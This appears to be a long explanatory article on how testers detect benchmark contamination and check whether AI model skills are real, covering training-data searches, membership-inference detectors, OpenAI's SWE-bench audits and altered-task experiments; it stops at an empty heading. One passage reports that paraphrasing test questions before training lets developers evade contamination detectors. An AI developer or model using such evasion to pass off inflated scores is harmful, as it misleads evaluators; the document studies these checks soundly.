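The company also could not search everything the model was trained on. It built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a Google model that takes images and text as input, and Google has not published Gemma's training data. Physical Intelligence thinks some of the robot's knowledge probably came from this web-scale training. The robot also got the order of the steps from spoken instructions. The search makes it plausible that the robot combined skills it had learned separately, but it doesn't establish that the task was new to the model.

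### What an empty result shows

Finding nothing is only good evidence if the search would probably have found something that was there. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the data contains the relevant material, and *d* the probability that the search would detect it if so. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the material is there anyway becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

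Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first, so *p* is 0.5. If the search detects 90 percent of what it looks for, an empty result lowers the probability to 9 percent. If it detects 10 percent, the probability only falls to 47 percent, so the tester learns almost nothing from an empty result.

Whether a search finds relevant documents depends first on how much of the training data it covers. A search of a random 1 percent of a corpus has a 99 percent chance of missing a single relevant document. If 300 relevant documents are scattered through the corpus, the same search has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Partial searches are therefore reasonable for common material, such as explanations of the Caesar cipher, but not for rare material.

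A public corpus is a risky substitute for the one a developer used. Xu and colleagues checked benchmarks by dividing each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and calling the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of them appeared in a corpus. For SQuAD, a reading test, they checked the passages that the questions refer to. By this measure, 2.7 percent of the sampled SQuAD questions were dirty in one web crawl from early 2025, and 33 percent were in the next. If a model was trained on the later crawl, someone who searched only the earlier one would badly underestimate how much of SQuAD was in its training data.

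The wording of a problem affects the search results just as much. By the same measure, at most 1.4 percent of MBPP's programming exercises were dirty in each of the four corpora that Xu and colleagues tabulate in the body of their paper. Yet Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data and found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise. The corpora differ, but the gap arises mainly because the first search looked for the same characters and the second looked for the same problem.

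The search also has to include post-training data and synthetic data. The copied ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement learning set, so a search of the web text would have missed them. Synthetic exercises are easy to overlook because they may not resemble anything on the web, and a developer may have bought them or generated them with another company's model.

A tester can estimate *d* by collecting solved cipher messages known to be in the corpus, for instance by browsing puzzle forums, and counting how many the planned queries catch. If the queries miss half, the tester should have much less confidence in an empty result. Anyone who reports finding no examples should therefore list the queries they used and the datasets and training stages they searched.

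### Who can search

Anyone can search the training data of a few open models, though these usually aren't the ones that make the news. Infini-gram and the ROOTS tool have public web pages, and OLMoTrace works inside the Allen Institute for AI's public chat service. For most leading models, only the developer can run a full search, so outsiders have to trust the developer's account or search a public corpus as a stand-in.

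Two laws give outsiders a little more information about training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Under the template, developers name large public datasets, provide information about synthetic data, and list the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of text they supplied, or fewer for small companies. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets in general terms, including their sources, their approximate size, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

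Neither law requires a developer to release the data, and a summary this general can't show whether a corpus contained a solved message at shift 8. It may list a puzzle forum, which would make exposure to ciphers likely, but the forum's absence is weak evidence because the list omits 90 percent of domains. The names of public datasets are more useful, because outsiders can search those datasets. A relevant hit can refute a claim that the model never saw a task, but empty searches can't confirm the claim, because outsiders can't search the rest of the data.

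## Detecting exposure when the training data is closed

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still look for traces the data left in the model. Membership inference methods use a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. The tester has to start with a particular text, such as a benchmark question or a page of a book. These methods can therefore help to show that a model trained on a published test, but they can't rule out that something in training taught it a skill, because the tester would have to think of every text that might have.

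Many of the methods also need the probability that the model assigns to each token of the tester's text. Anyone can compute this for a model with downloadable weights, but some commercial services don't provide it, so their customers can only examine what the model writes.

### Scoring a single text

Training makes the texts in the corpus more probable, so a model should usually predict them better than similar texts it has not seen. The simplest score is the loss, which for a text of *N* tokens is

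loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

A low loss on a text is weak evidence by itself that the model was trained on that text. Any competent model predicts a list of the months almost perfectly, whether or not it has seen the particular page the list comes from.

In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tried to identify training texts without access to the training data, using a score called Min-K% Prob. They reasoned that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, such as an unfamiliar name, and that a text from training contains fewer. The score is the average log probability of the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text. They set K to 20, so the score for a passage of 100 tokens depends only on the 20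 least probable ones.

Researchers usually measure such detectors by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 over five models, and plain loss averaged 0.67. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training text.

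### Detectors that picked up dates

Both averages come from WikiMIA, a test set that Shi and colleagues made from Wikipedia pages about events. The 394 "members" were pages from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on. The 394 "non-members" were pages created in 2023 or later, which the models could not have trained on. But the two groups also differ in date. A page from 2023 names people and events that no model from 2022 would predict, so the model will assign very low probabilities to the page's least probable tokens. A 2016 page that the model had never trained on might still score like a member.

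The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. To test whether GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books, Shi and colleagues chose a threshold that separated 50 books known to be memorized by ChatGPT from 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 older books, and it flagged more than half the excerpts in nearly 90 of them. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but a threshold chosen this way could also flag a book because of its age.

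Das and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by using classifiers that were given only the texts, without access to the model. According to Shihab, Akter and Sharma's *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), these classifiers did as well as membership inference methods or better. Shihab and colleagues ran the same check on their own data and found that a text-only classifier had an AUC of about 0.95 when members and non-members came from different corpora, but close to 0.5 when a single corpus was split at random. In 2024, Duan and colleagues had already compared training texts from the Pile with held-out texts from the same corpus and found membership inference near chance. WikiMIA is still used, though, for example in *Gap-K%* (2026), which tests a newer detector on it and on Duan and colleagues' data.

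The most careful comparison so far is *OLMO-DETECT* (2026), by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, a group unrelated to the WikiMIA project. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where they could, in date and quality. They also discarded any non-member if at least 20 percent of its 13-grams occurred in the training data. A text-only classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52, so the text alone gave almost no indication of whether a passage was in the training data.

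Under these conditions, two of the 18 methods tied for the best AUC, 0.68, and the 15 that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. Min-K% Prob scored 0.66. One of the top two is among the oldest and simplest methods, and compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. When the researchers stopped matching the texts, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC for plain loss rose by 0.29, while the AUC for the compression method fell by 0.31. A reader therefore can't correct a result from unmatched texts by subtracting a fixed amount.

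Exercises from purpose-built mathematics datasets were much easier to detect than other data. The better methods averaged 0.86 on these exercises and 0.59 on everything else. With the largest models, most of the leading methods separated the GSM8K questions used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because the web pages in the test appeared in training an average of nine times each but were harder to detect than a set of mathematics solutions that averaged 1.5 appearances. Benchmark questions often resemble these exercises more than web pages, so detection will probably work better on benchmarks than the overall figure of 0.68 suggests. But the tester still needs comparable questions that the model has certainly not seen.

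### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a model was trained on a benchmark by comparing the probability it assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in other orders. The published order is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that has never seen the file should not favor that order, but a model trained on the file may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which question follows which.

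The tester joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and computes its probability under the model, then does the same for many random orders. If there are *s* shuffled versions and *b* of them are more probable than the published one, then

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *s*)

When none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, *p* is 0.01. If the model had not seen the benchmark, the published order would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 orders, so it would come first by chance once in 100 tests.

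Simple shuffling can produce very small values of *p* only with a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the benchmark into 50 consecutive pieces and shuffled the questions within each. For each piece, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. They then used a standard *t*-test to check whether the 50 differences were above zero on average. In one case this gave a *p* of about 2 in 100 billion, which would have taken about 100 billion shuffles to reach by simple shuffling.

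To check the test, researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets of about 1,000 questions or fewer, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. When the researchers applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

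The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues ensured this by shuffling their test sets before training. Many real benchmarks put related questions next to each other, and a model that was never trained on the file could still assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. This makes the results of *MEGAVERSE* (2023) hard to interpret. The paper applied the ordering test to multilingual benchmarks, with a threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in every model but one. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQUAD, is a reading test with several questions about each passage.

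The test can also miss real exposure. A model doesn't learn the published order of the questions if the developer shuffled them before training, or if they appeared in the training data one at a time on different web pages.

### Asking the model to fill in the rest

Completion tests need only the model's written output. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and checks how closely its continuation matches the original. In other versions, the tester hides a name in a passage and asks the model to supply it, or asks the model to pick the original passage from a list that also contains three paraphrases.

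A long, exact continuation is strong evidence of exposure, because the text could have continued in so many other ways. Failure to produce one is only weak evidence against exposure, since models forget most of what they train on, as BLOOM did with its passage from *Macbeth*. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested completion and both variants on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got AUCs of about 0.5, which is chance level. They used excerpts from scientific papers and Wikipedia articles and assumed that the models had trained on the excerpts from 2020. Some of those excerpts may not have been in the training data, which would also push the AUCs towards 0.5.

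Multiple-choice questions allow a neater test. The tester hides one of the wrong options, tells the model which option is right, and asks for the exact wording of the hidden one. Knowing the subject doesn't help much in guessing which wrong answer the examiner wrote. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 MMLU questions and six models. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2 percent of the time. A few of these matches may be good guesses, since the fourth option is easy to work out if the other three are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II". But chance would produce almost no exact matches, so most of the models had probably seen some of the questions.

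Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure is much higher, at 72.5 percent of questions. They counted a question as memorized if the model got half the words of the hidden option or could supply a missing word in the question itself. Someone who knows the subject can often do either. The figure also includes DeepSeek-R1, which never matched a hidden option or a missing word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches. The researchers called this "distributed memorization". But R1 answered only 29 percent of ordinary MMLU questions correctly in their tests, barely better than guessing, while DeepSeek-V3 got 68 percent, so it seems more likely that something went wrong in how they prompted R1 or read its answers.

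Benchmark makers can also plant evidence in advance by putting a long random code, often called a canary string, in every file of the benchmark. Developers can discard any document that contains the code before training, and testers can ask a trained model to complete it. A code of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a model that writes it out correctly was almost certainly trained on text containing it, though perhaps only a page that quoted the code without the questions. A model that can't complete the code may still have been trained on the questions, because people often copy them without it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers filter strictly by canary strings and that benchmark makers also protect their files with passwords.

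### Judging a whole dataset

Other methods combine weak evidence from many questions. ConStat, from 2024, looks for inflated scores rather than memorized text. It needs a second benchmark that tests the same skills, and scores on both benchmarks from a group of reference models. Suppose that models scoring 60 percent on the second benchmark usually score about 62 on the first. If the suspect model scores 60 on the second and 75 on the first, its score on the first is about 13 points higher than expected. Shihab and colleagues note that this gap doesn't show what share of the questions the model saw. Training on the first benchmark's format could also produce such a gap, and if the reference models were contaminated too, the gap would be too small.

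CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, relies on the fact that examples in a prompt usually help a model with unfamiliar material. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute the average log probability of one item's tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again.
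3. Repeat for the other items, and report the percentage for which the extra item made things worse.

If the model already knows the dataset's style and format, the extra item adds little and may disrupt recall of memorized text. The CoDeC researchers treat scores above 80 percent as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 percent, but some reached 60, so they also advise comparing several models on the same dataset. In their tests, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9 percent. But the unseen datasets included recent benchmarks and news, so they differed from the training data in type as well as date.

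A third method, LLM Dataset Inference, computes loss and similar scores for the suspect texts and for texts known to be absent from the training data, then tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model on average. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference adapts this method for testers who have no unseen texts, using a small language model to write imitations of the suspect texts for comparison.

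Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and both forms of dataset inference on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 outcomes were correct, and the failures followed from how each method works. In one experiment, the researchers tested models of four sizes with sets of 2,000 documents from four parts of the Pile. Each set came from either the training split or the held-out split, which made 32 cases, half of them training data. CoDeC flagged all 32 as training data, so it was wrong about the 16 held-out cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 right, because 2,000 documents are too few to train a generator that imitates them well. With a generator trained on far more text, it got 23 right.

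LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pile, with 28 of 32 correct. On real benchmarks it was right in 12 of 18 cases, fewer than the 15 it would have gotten right by answering "not exposed" every time. It correctly detected that OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. The method compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style.

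CoDeC cannot distinguish one half of a dataset from the other, which is a serious fault for checking whether a model saw particular test items. The fault matters less for checking a claim that a model was never trained for a skill. In Zawalski and colleagues' experiments, further training on part of MMLU also raised the CoDeC score on MMLU questions the model had not seen. A high score therefore suggests that the model trained on something very similar to the test, which would be enough to cast doubt on the claim.

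All these methods assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Shihab and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that developers can easily evade contamination detectors, and a later study by Wang and colleagues with similar findings for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Rewording the questions before training on them helps hide the exposure. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each question in a reading set and measured how far this moved the loss on the originals, compared with the loss on questions it had not seen. Exact copies moved it by about 1.0 standard deviation and paraphrases by 0.7. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect.

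### How much an audit could miss

As with a search of the training data, an empty result means little if the audit was weak. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for how much exposure an audit could miss. It depends on *m*, the number of separate benchmark items tested, and on *e*, which measures how well the detector tells seen items from unseen ones:

*e* = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items

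Several paraphrases of one question, or repeated answers to it, count as a single item.

If the model saw a share α of the items, the benchmark's average score moves by α*e* standard deviations. Averaging over *m* items reduces the random error to 1/√*m* of a standard deviation, so the shift is α*e*√*m* times the size of the error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting exposure, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an audit needs this to be about 2.486. The smallest share it can reliably detect is therefore

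α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an *e* of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58, the average in OLMo-Detect. At that *e*, the smallest detectable share of seen items is about 37 percent with 500 items and about 12 percent with 5,000. If a model had seen 150 questions of a 500-question benchmark, an audit with this detector would miss the exposure more than a third of the time. A detector with an AUC of 0.68 has an *e* of about 0.66 and could detect a share as small as about 17 percent with 500 items.

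Shihab and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable when *m* is small. When they used it to plan audits in nine experiments that had passed their validity checks, it gave sizes of 14 to 72 items. The audits were meant to detect the exposure 80 percent of the time, but their actual detection rates ranged from 1 to 74 percent. The researchers got better results by simulating the actual test on items whose status they knew.

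Measuring *e* requires some items that the model has certainly seen and some that it certainly has not, and outsiders seldom have both for a closed model. They can still estimate what the audit would have missed under several plausible values of *e*, and a report of "no evidence of contamination" should include at least those estimates.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

The strongest evidence about closed models has come from getting them to reproduce test material. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or requested feature, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The changes that the projects' programmers eventually made are public, because the projects are.

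OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's identifier, description, tests and official fix, and could try different prompts for up to 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much new, specific information each reply contained. In cases that looked like strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

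All three models reproduced specific material from some problems:

- Gemini, given only a problem's identifier, produced details of the description and the official fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames.
- GPT-5.2, given part of a description, wrote the official fix for a login function in Django, a popular web framework. The fix included a condition about passwords that the hint had not mentioned.
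- Claude named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word.

The Claude example is weaker than the others. Claude quoted lines that the official fix deleted. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so a model could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark. OpenAI also published examples rather than the share of problems each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that the models had seen some of the material but not how much.

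Proof of exposure doesn't establish that exposure caused a score. The Django fix is two lines long, and a strong model might well have written it from the description alone. OpenAI made a better case for an effect by examining the hidden tests. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that were not part of the described task. To pass one problem, a program had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description.

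A model that understands the task will still usually fail a problem like this unless it can recall the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", and the model wrote in its reasoning that the option might have been added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned this from public material about later versions. Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the previous six months. Recall could have produced differences of that size, though it didn't necessarily produce the whole rise. Measuring its effect requires comparing scores with and without the suspect problems, as Anthropic's memorization screen for SWE-bench is meant to do.

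OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of exposure with SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit that checked the 731 public problems for flaws rather than exposure. AI agents under human supervision found 27.4 percent of the problems broken, and engineers who reviewed them separately found 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30 percent.

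By then the best models were passing 80.3 percent of the problems, up from 23.3 percent eight months earlier. If about 30 percent of the problems were broken, at least 10 points of that score came from broken problems. The engineers picked lenient tests, which an incomplete solution could pass, as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Those tests could account for most of the 10 points, and lucky guesses and remembered fixes for the rest. The pass rate alone can't separate these causes.

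## Changing the task to see whether success survives

An outsider who cannot search the training data or find traces of it in the model can still change the task. When an item changes but its difficulty stays the same, a model that has learned a general method should remain about as accurate, while a model that recalls the item, or uses a procedure that works only for one familiar version of it, should become less accurate.

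Keeping the difficulty constant is the hard part. The drop that a tester measures is

accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered task = *R* + *D*

where *R* is what familiarity with the original contributed and *D* is what the alteration cost in extra difficulty. The tester sees only the sum. A drop is evidence of recall if there is reason to think that *D* is small. A steady score is evidence against recall unless the alteration made the task easier. Even then, the altered version may have been in the training data too, so a steady score supports the first premise, that the capability is real, much better than the second.

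### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks that language models usually did well. One was the addition of two-digit numbers. In base 10, 47 + 36 is 83, because 7 and 6 make thirteen, so you write 3 and carry 1. In base 9 the digits stop at 8 and each column carries at nine. Thirteen is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. Everything else about the procedure stays the same. (A fair test leaves out sums such as 21 + 34, which come to 55 in both bases, because a model that ignored the instruction would get them right.)

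These are the percentages that GPT-4 got right in early 2023:

| Base | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The last column reports a comprehension check. A model might fail at base 9 because it misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers also asked which number follows a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). GPT-4 usually answered correctly, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of its drop in score. An early version of Claude passed the check for base 9 less than half the time, so its score of under 1 percent on the sums is hard to interpret.

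Difficulty also doesn't explain very well which bases GPT-4 did better in. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because its answers have more digits on average. But by that reasoning base 8 should be harder still, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, unlike bases 9 and 11.

In the column with examples, where the prompt included 16 worked sums, the gap between bases 9 and 10 shrank from about 60 points to under 12, and the gap between bases 8 and 10 disappeared. GPT-4 either already had most of the procedure or could learn it from the prompt, so its score without examples understated what it could do. Wu and colleagues concluded that these models both reason and recite.

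Their other tasks fit that description. On programming problems where it matters whether a list starts at position 0 or 1, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5 to 40.5 percent when the researchers told it to count from 1. On logic problems rewritten so that the premises contradicted common sense, its success rate fell only from 98.8 to 82.7 percent.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Rotation ciphers control for difficulty better than arithmetic does. Shifting letters by 2 requires less counting than shifting them by 13 (rot-13), yet GPT-4 did far better at rot-13, which is about 60 times more common in web text.

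McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in other pairs of tasks. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It correctly translated 42 percent of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 percent into a rare form.

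An experiment by Musawi and Lu works as a comprehension check for the ciphers. They had GPT-4o write out a table showing which letter replaces which before it gave the message. Nearly all its tables were in a valid format, and every valid one was correct. With ordinary words, it then got 80 percent of the messages right at shift 3, 10 percent at shift 6 and 2 percent at shift 9. GPT-4o could write out the rule at each shift but could apply it reliably only where the results were familiar.

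Those numbers are out of date. McCoy and colleagues compared common and rare versions of five tasks, and OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, did about equally well on both versions of each. But a model that gets everything right can't show a gap in accuracy, so they also tested harder items and counted the tokens o1 used for reasoning. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Familiarity still helped o1, though often only by reducing the number of tokens it needed.

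### When the altered task is harder

A model can fail a longer task without having memorized the short one, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, had models count how often given words occur in a paragraph. With paragraphs of at least 150 words, o1 counted six words at once correctly in 95 percent of cases, allowing five attempts. With at least 2,000 words, its success rate fell below 40 percent even with only three words to count, though it is very unlikely to have memorized the counts for the shorter paragraphs.

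This makes a more recent arithmetic experiment hard to interpret as a test of recall. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once, but an average of 40 percent of the base-7 multiplications went unsolved in all 32 attempts. This comparison changes the operation as well as the base. The multiplications also took an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt, with a limit of 10,240, so some attempts probably reached the limit before finishing.

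In the same study, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. If it had an 8 percent chance on every attempt, it would be expected to solve 1 − 0.92³², or 93 percent, within 32. It seems to have had a method that seldom worked, which is a different kind of failure from having no method, but it was still far from reliable. None of the eight models tested was among the leading models of 2026, so the experiment can't show how those would do.

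Malek and colleagues avoided the problem of difficulty by making the altered task easier. They took 97 well-known puzzles and edited each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because every meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3, and no two colours start with a difference divisible by 3. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

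Models that did well on the originals often failed the easy versions and reused steps from the harder solution. *D* should be negative here, so the drop is strong evidence of familiarity with the original. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers added a matched control that kept the logic of the easy version but changed the setting (to football fans who change teams, for example). Every model did better on these than on the edited puzzles. So the models could do the reasoning more often than their failures suggested, but the familiar wording misled them.

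Human results on the changed tasks would be useful, because someone who knows the chameleon puzzle might also read "15, 15 and 17" and give the old answer. For base 9, Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse under time pressure but would manage with enough time. That is a plausible hypothesis, but not a measured baseline. Human data matters even more when a test contradicts common knowledge. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models trained by reward fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent on problems with rules contrary to fact. Psychologists have long known that people also reason less well from premises they believe to be false, so part of that drop may be *D*.

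### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a closed bag that is labelled "chocolate" but full of popcorn, and the child has to say what Sam thinks is inside. Answering correctly requires the child to separate Sam's belief from the facts.

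In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He tested models on newly written stories of this type so that the exact items would not be in their training data. A version of GPT-3.5 solved 93 percent, a score he compared to that of nine-year-old children. He suggested that the ability had appeared as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

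Tomer Ullman of Harvard University replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think it held chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam could not read the label and when she had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average, since a model that tracked beliefs would not make them. He had altered only a few stories, but Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested more models on larger sets in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* They found that success was uneven and often depended on shallow cues. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.)

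Kosinski's 2024 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, built the alterations into the scoring. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and with reversed versions of all four. A model earned credit for a task only if it got all eight right. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93 percent in the first version solved 20 percent. The tasks were not identical, but most of the earlier success evidently did not survive the controls, so Ullman was right about the model he tested. GPT-4, released soon afterwards, solved 75 percent, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

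Later work made both failure and success harder to interpret. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi and colleagues altered the stories again to spell out the obvious inference, such as that a person who looks at a transparent bag recognizes what is in it. Models then did well. Ullman's alteration may therefore have added a step, and the models may have failed at that step rather than at reasoning about beliefs. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave GPT models and 1,907 people the same tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and hints, but worse at recognizing social blunders. Follow-up tests suggested that it was reluctant to commit to an answer about blunders, though it could usually tell which answer was more likely.

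All these experiments test whether the ability is real. They can't show whether it emerged "spontaneously", the word used in Kosinski's first title, because that depends on what was in the training data. Novels, news stories and psychology textbooks are full of people with mistaken beliefs, so a model that can't have memorized a new story about popcorn may still have practised the task during training.

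### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A similar argument followed *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), in which Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. One kind uses strings of letters. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

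Hodel and West (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replaced the ordinary alphabet with an invented one. Suppose the alphabet runs "g k a t m r". If "g k a" becomes "g k t", then "k a t" becomes "k a m". The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but a model can no longer rely on having seen the order of the letters thousands of times. Both groups also tested people and found that they continued to do well while the GPT models did much worse, so the drop can't be explained by the new problems being hard for everyone.

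The new problems could still be hard for language models in particular. Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that finding a letter's position in an arbitrary list and moving one or two places from it requires precise counting, which these models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

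This is a good answer to the charge that GPT-4 did not understand the analogy, since it had to identify the rule before it could write a program to apply it. It is a weaker defence of the original claim, because GPT-3 had no tool for running programs and its success in the ordinary alphabet may have depended on having memorised that alphabet. A human baseline shows that an altered task is easy for people, but a further control is needed to find out which part of the task caused the model to fail.

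### Changing the numbers in a word problem

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school-level problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models probably imitate reasoning steps from their training data. In a second test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Many models subtracted the five, and scores on the test fell by up to 65 points.

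In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) disputed the first result. The test had only 100 original problems, so a score of 90 percent has a standard error of three points, and a drop of a few points can easily be chance. They also noted that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. The strongest models' scores hardly changed when only names and numbers were changed. The drop caused by irrelevant clauses was too large to be chance, but those clauses give the reader an extra decision to make, so *D* is clearly above zero. Pupils who have learned that every number in a school problem matters may well subtract the small kiwis too.

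Noise is also a problem for tests that change only the wording. Reddy and Karmakar rewrote 100 MMLU questions and reported an average drop of 5.1 points for six models. However, GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, gained 9 points. For a second kind of rewording, which describes things indirectly instead of naming them, the paper gives the average drop as 7.0 points in one table and 11.5 in another. We can conclude little from these results except that such tests need more questions, written by someone other than a tested model.

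### Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview

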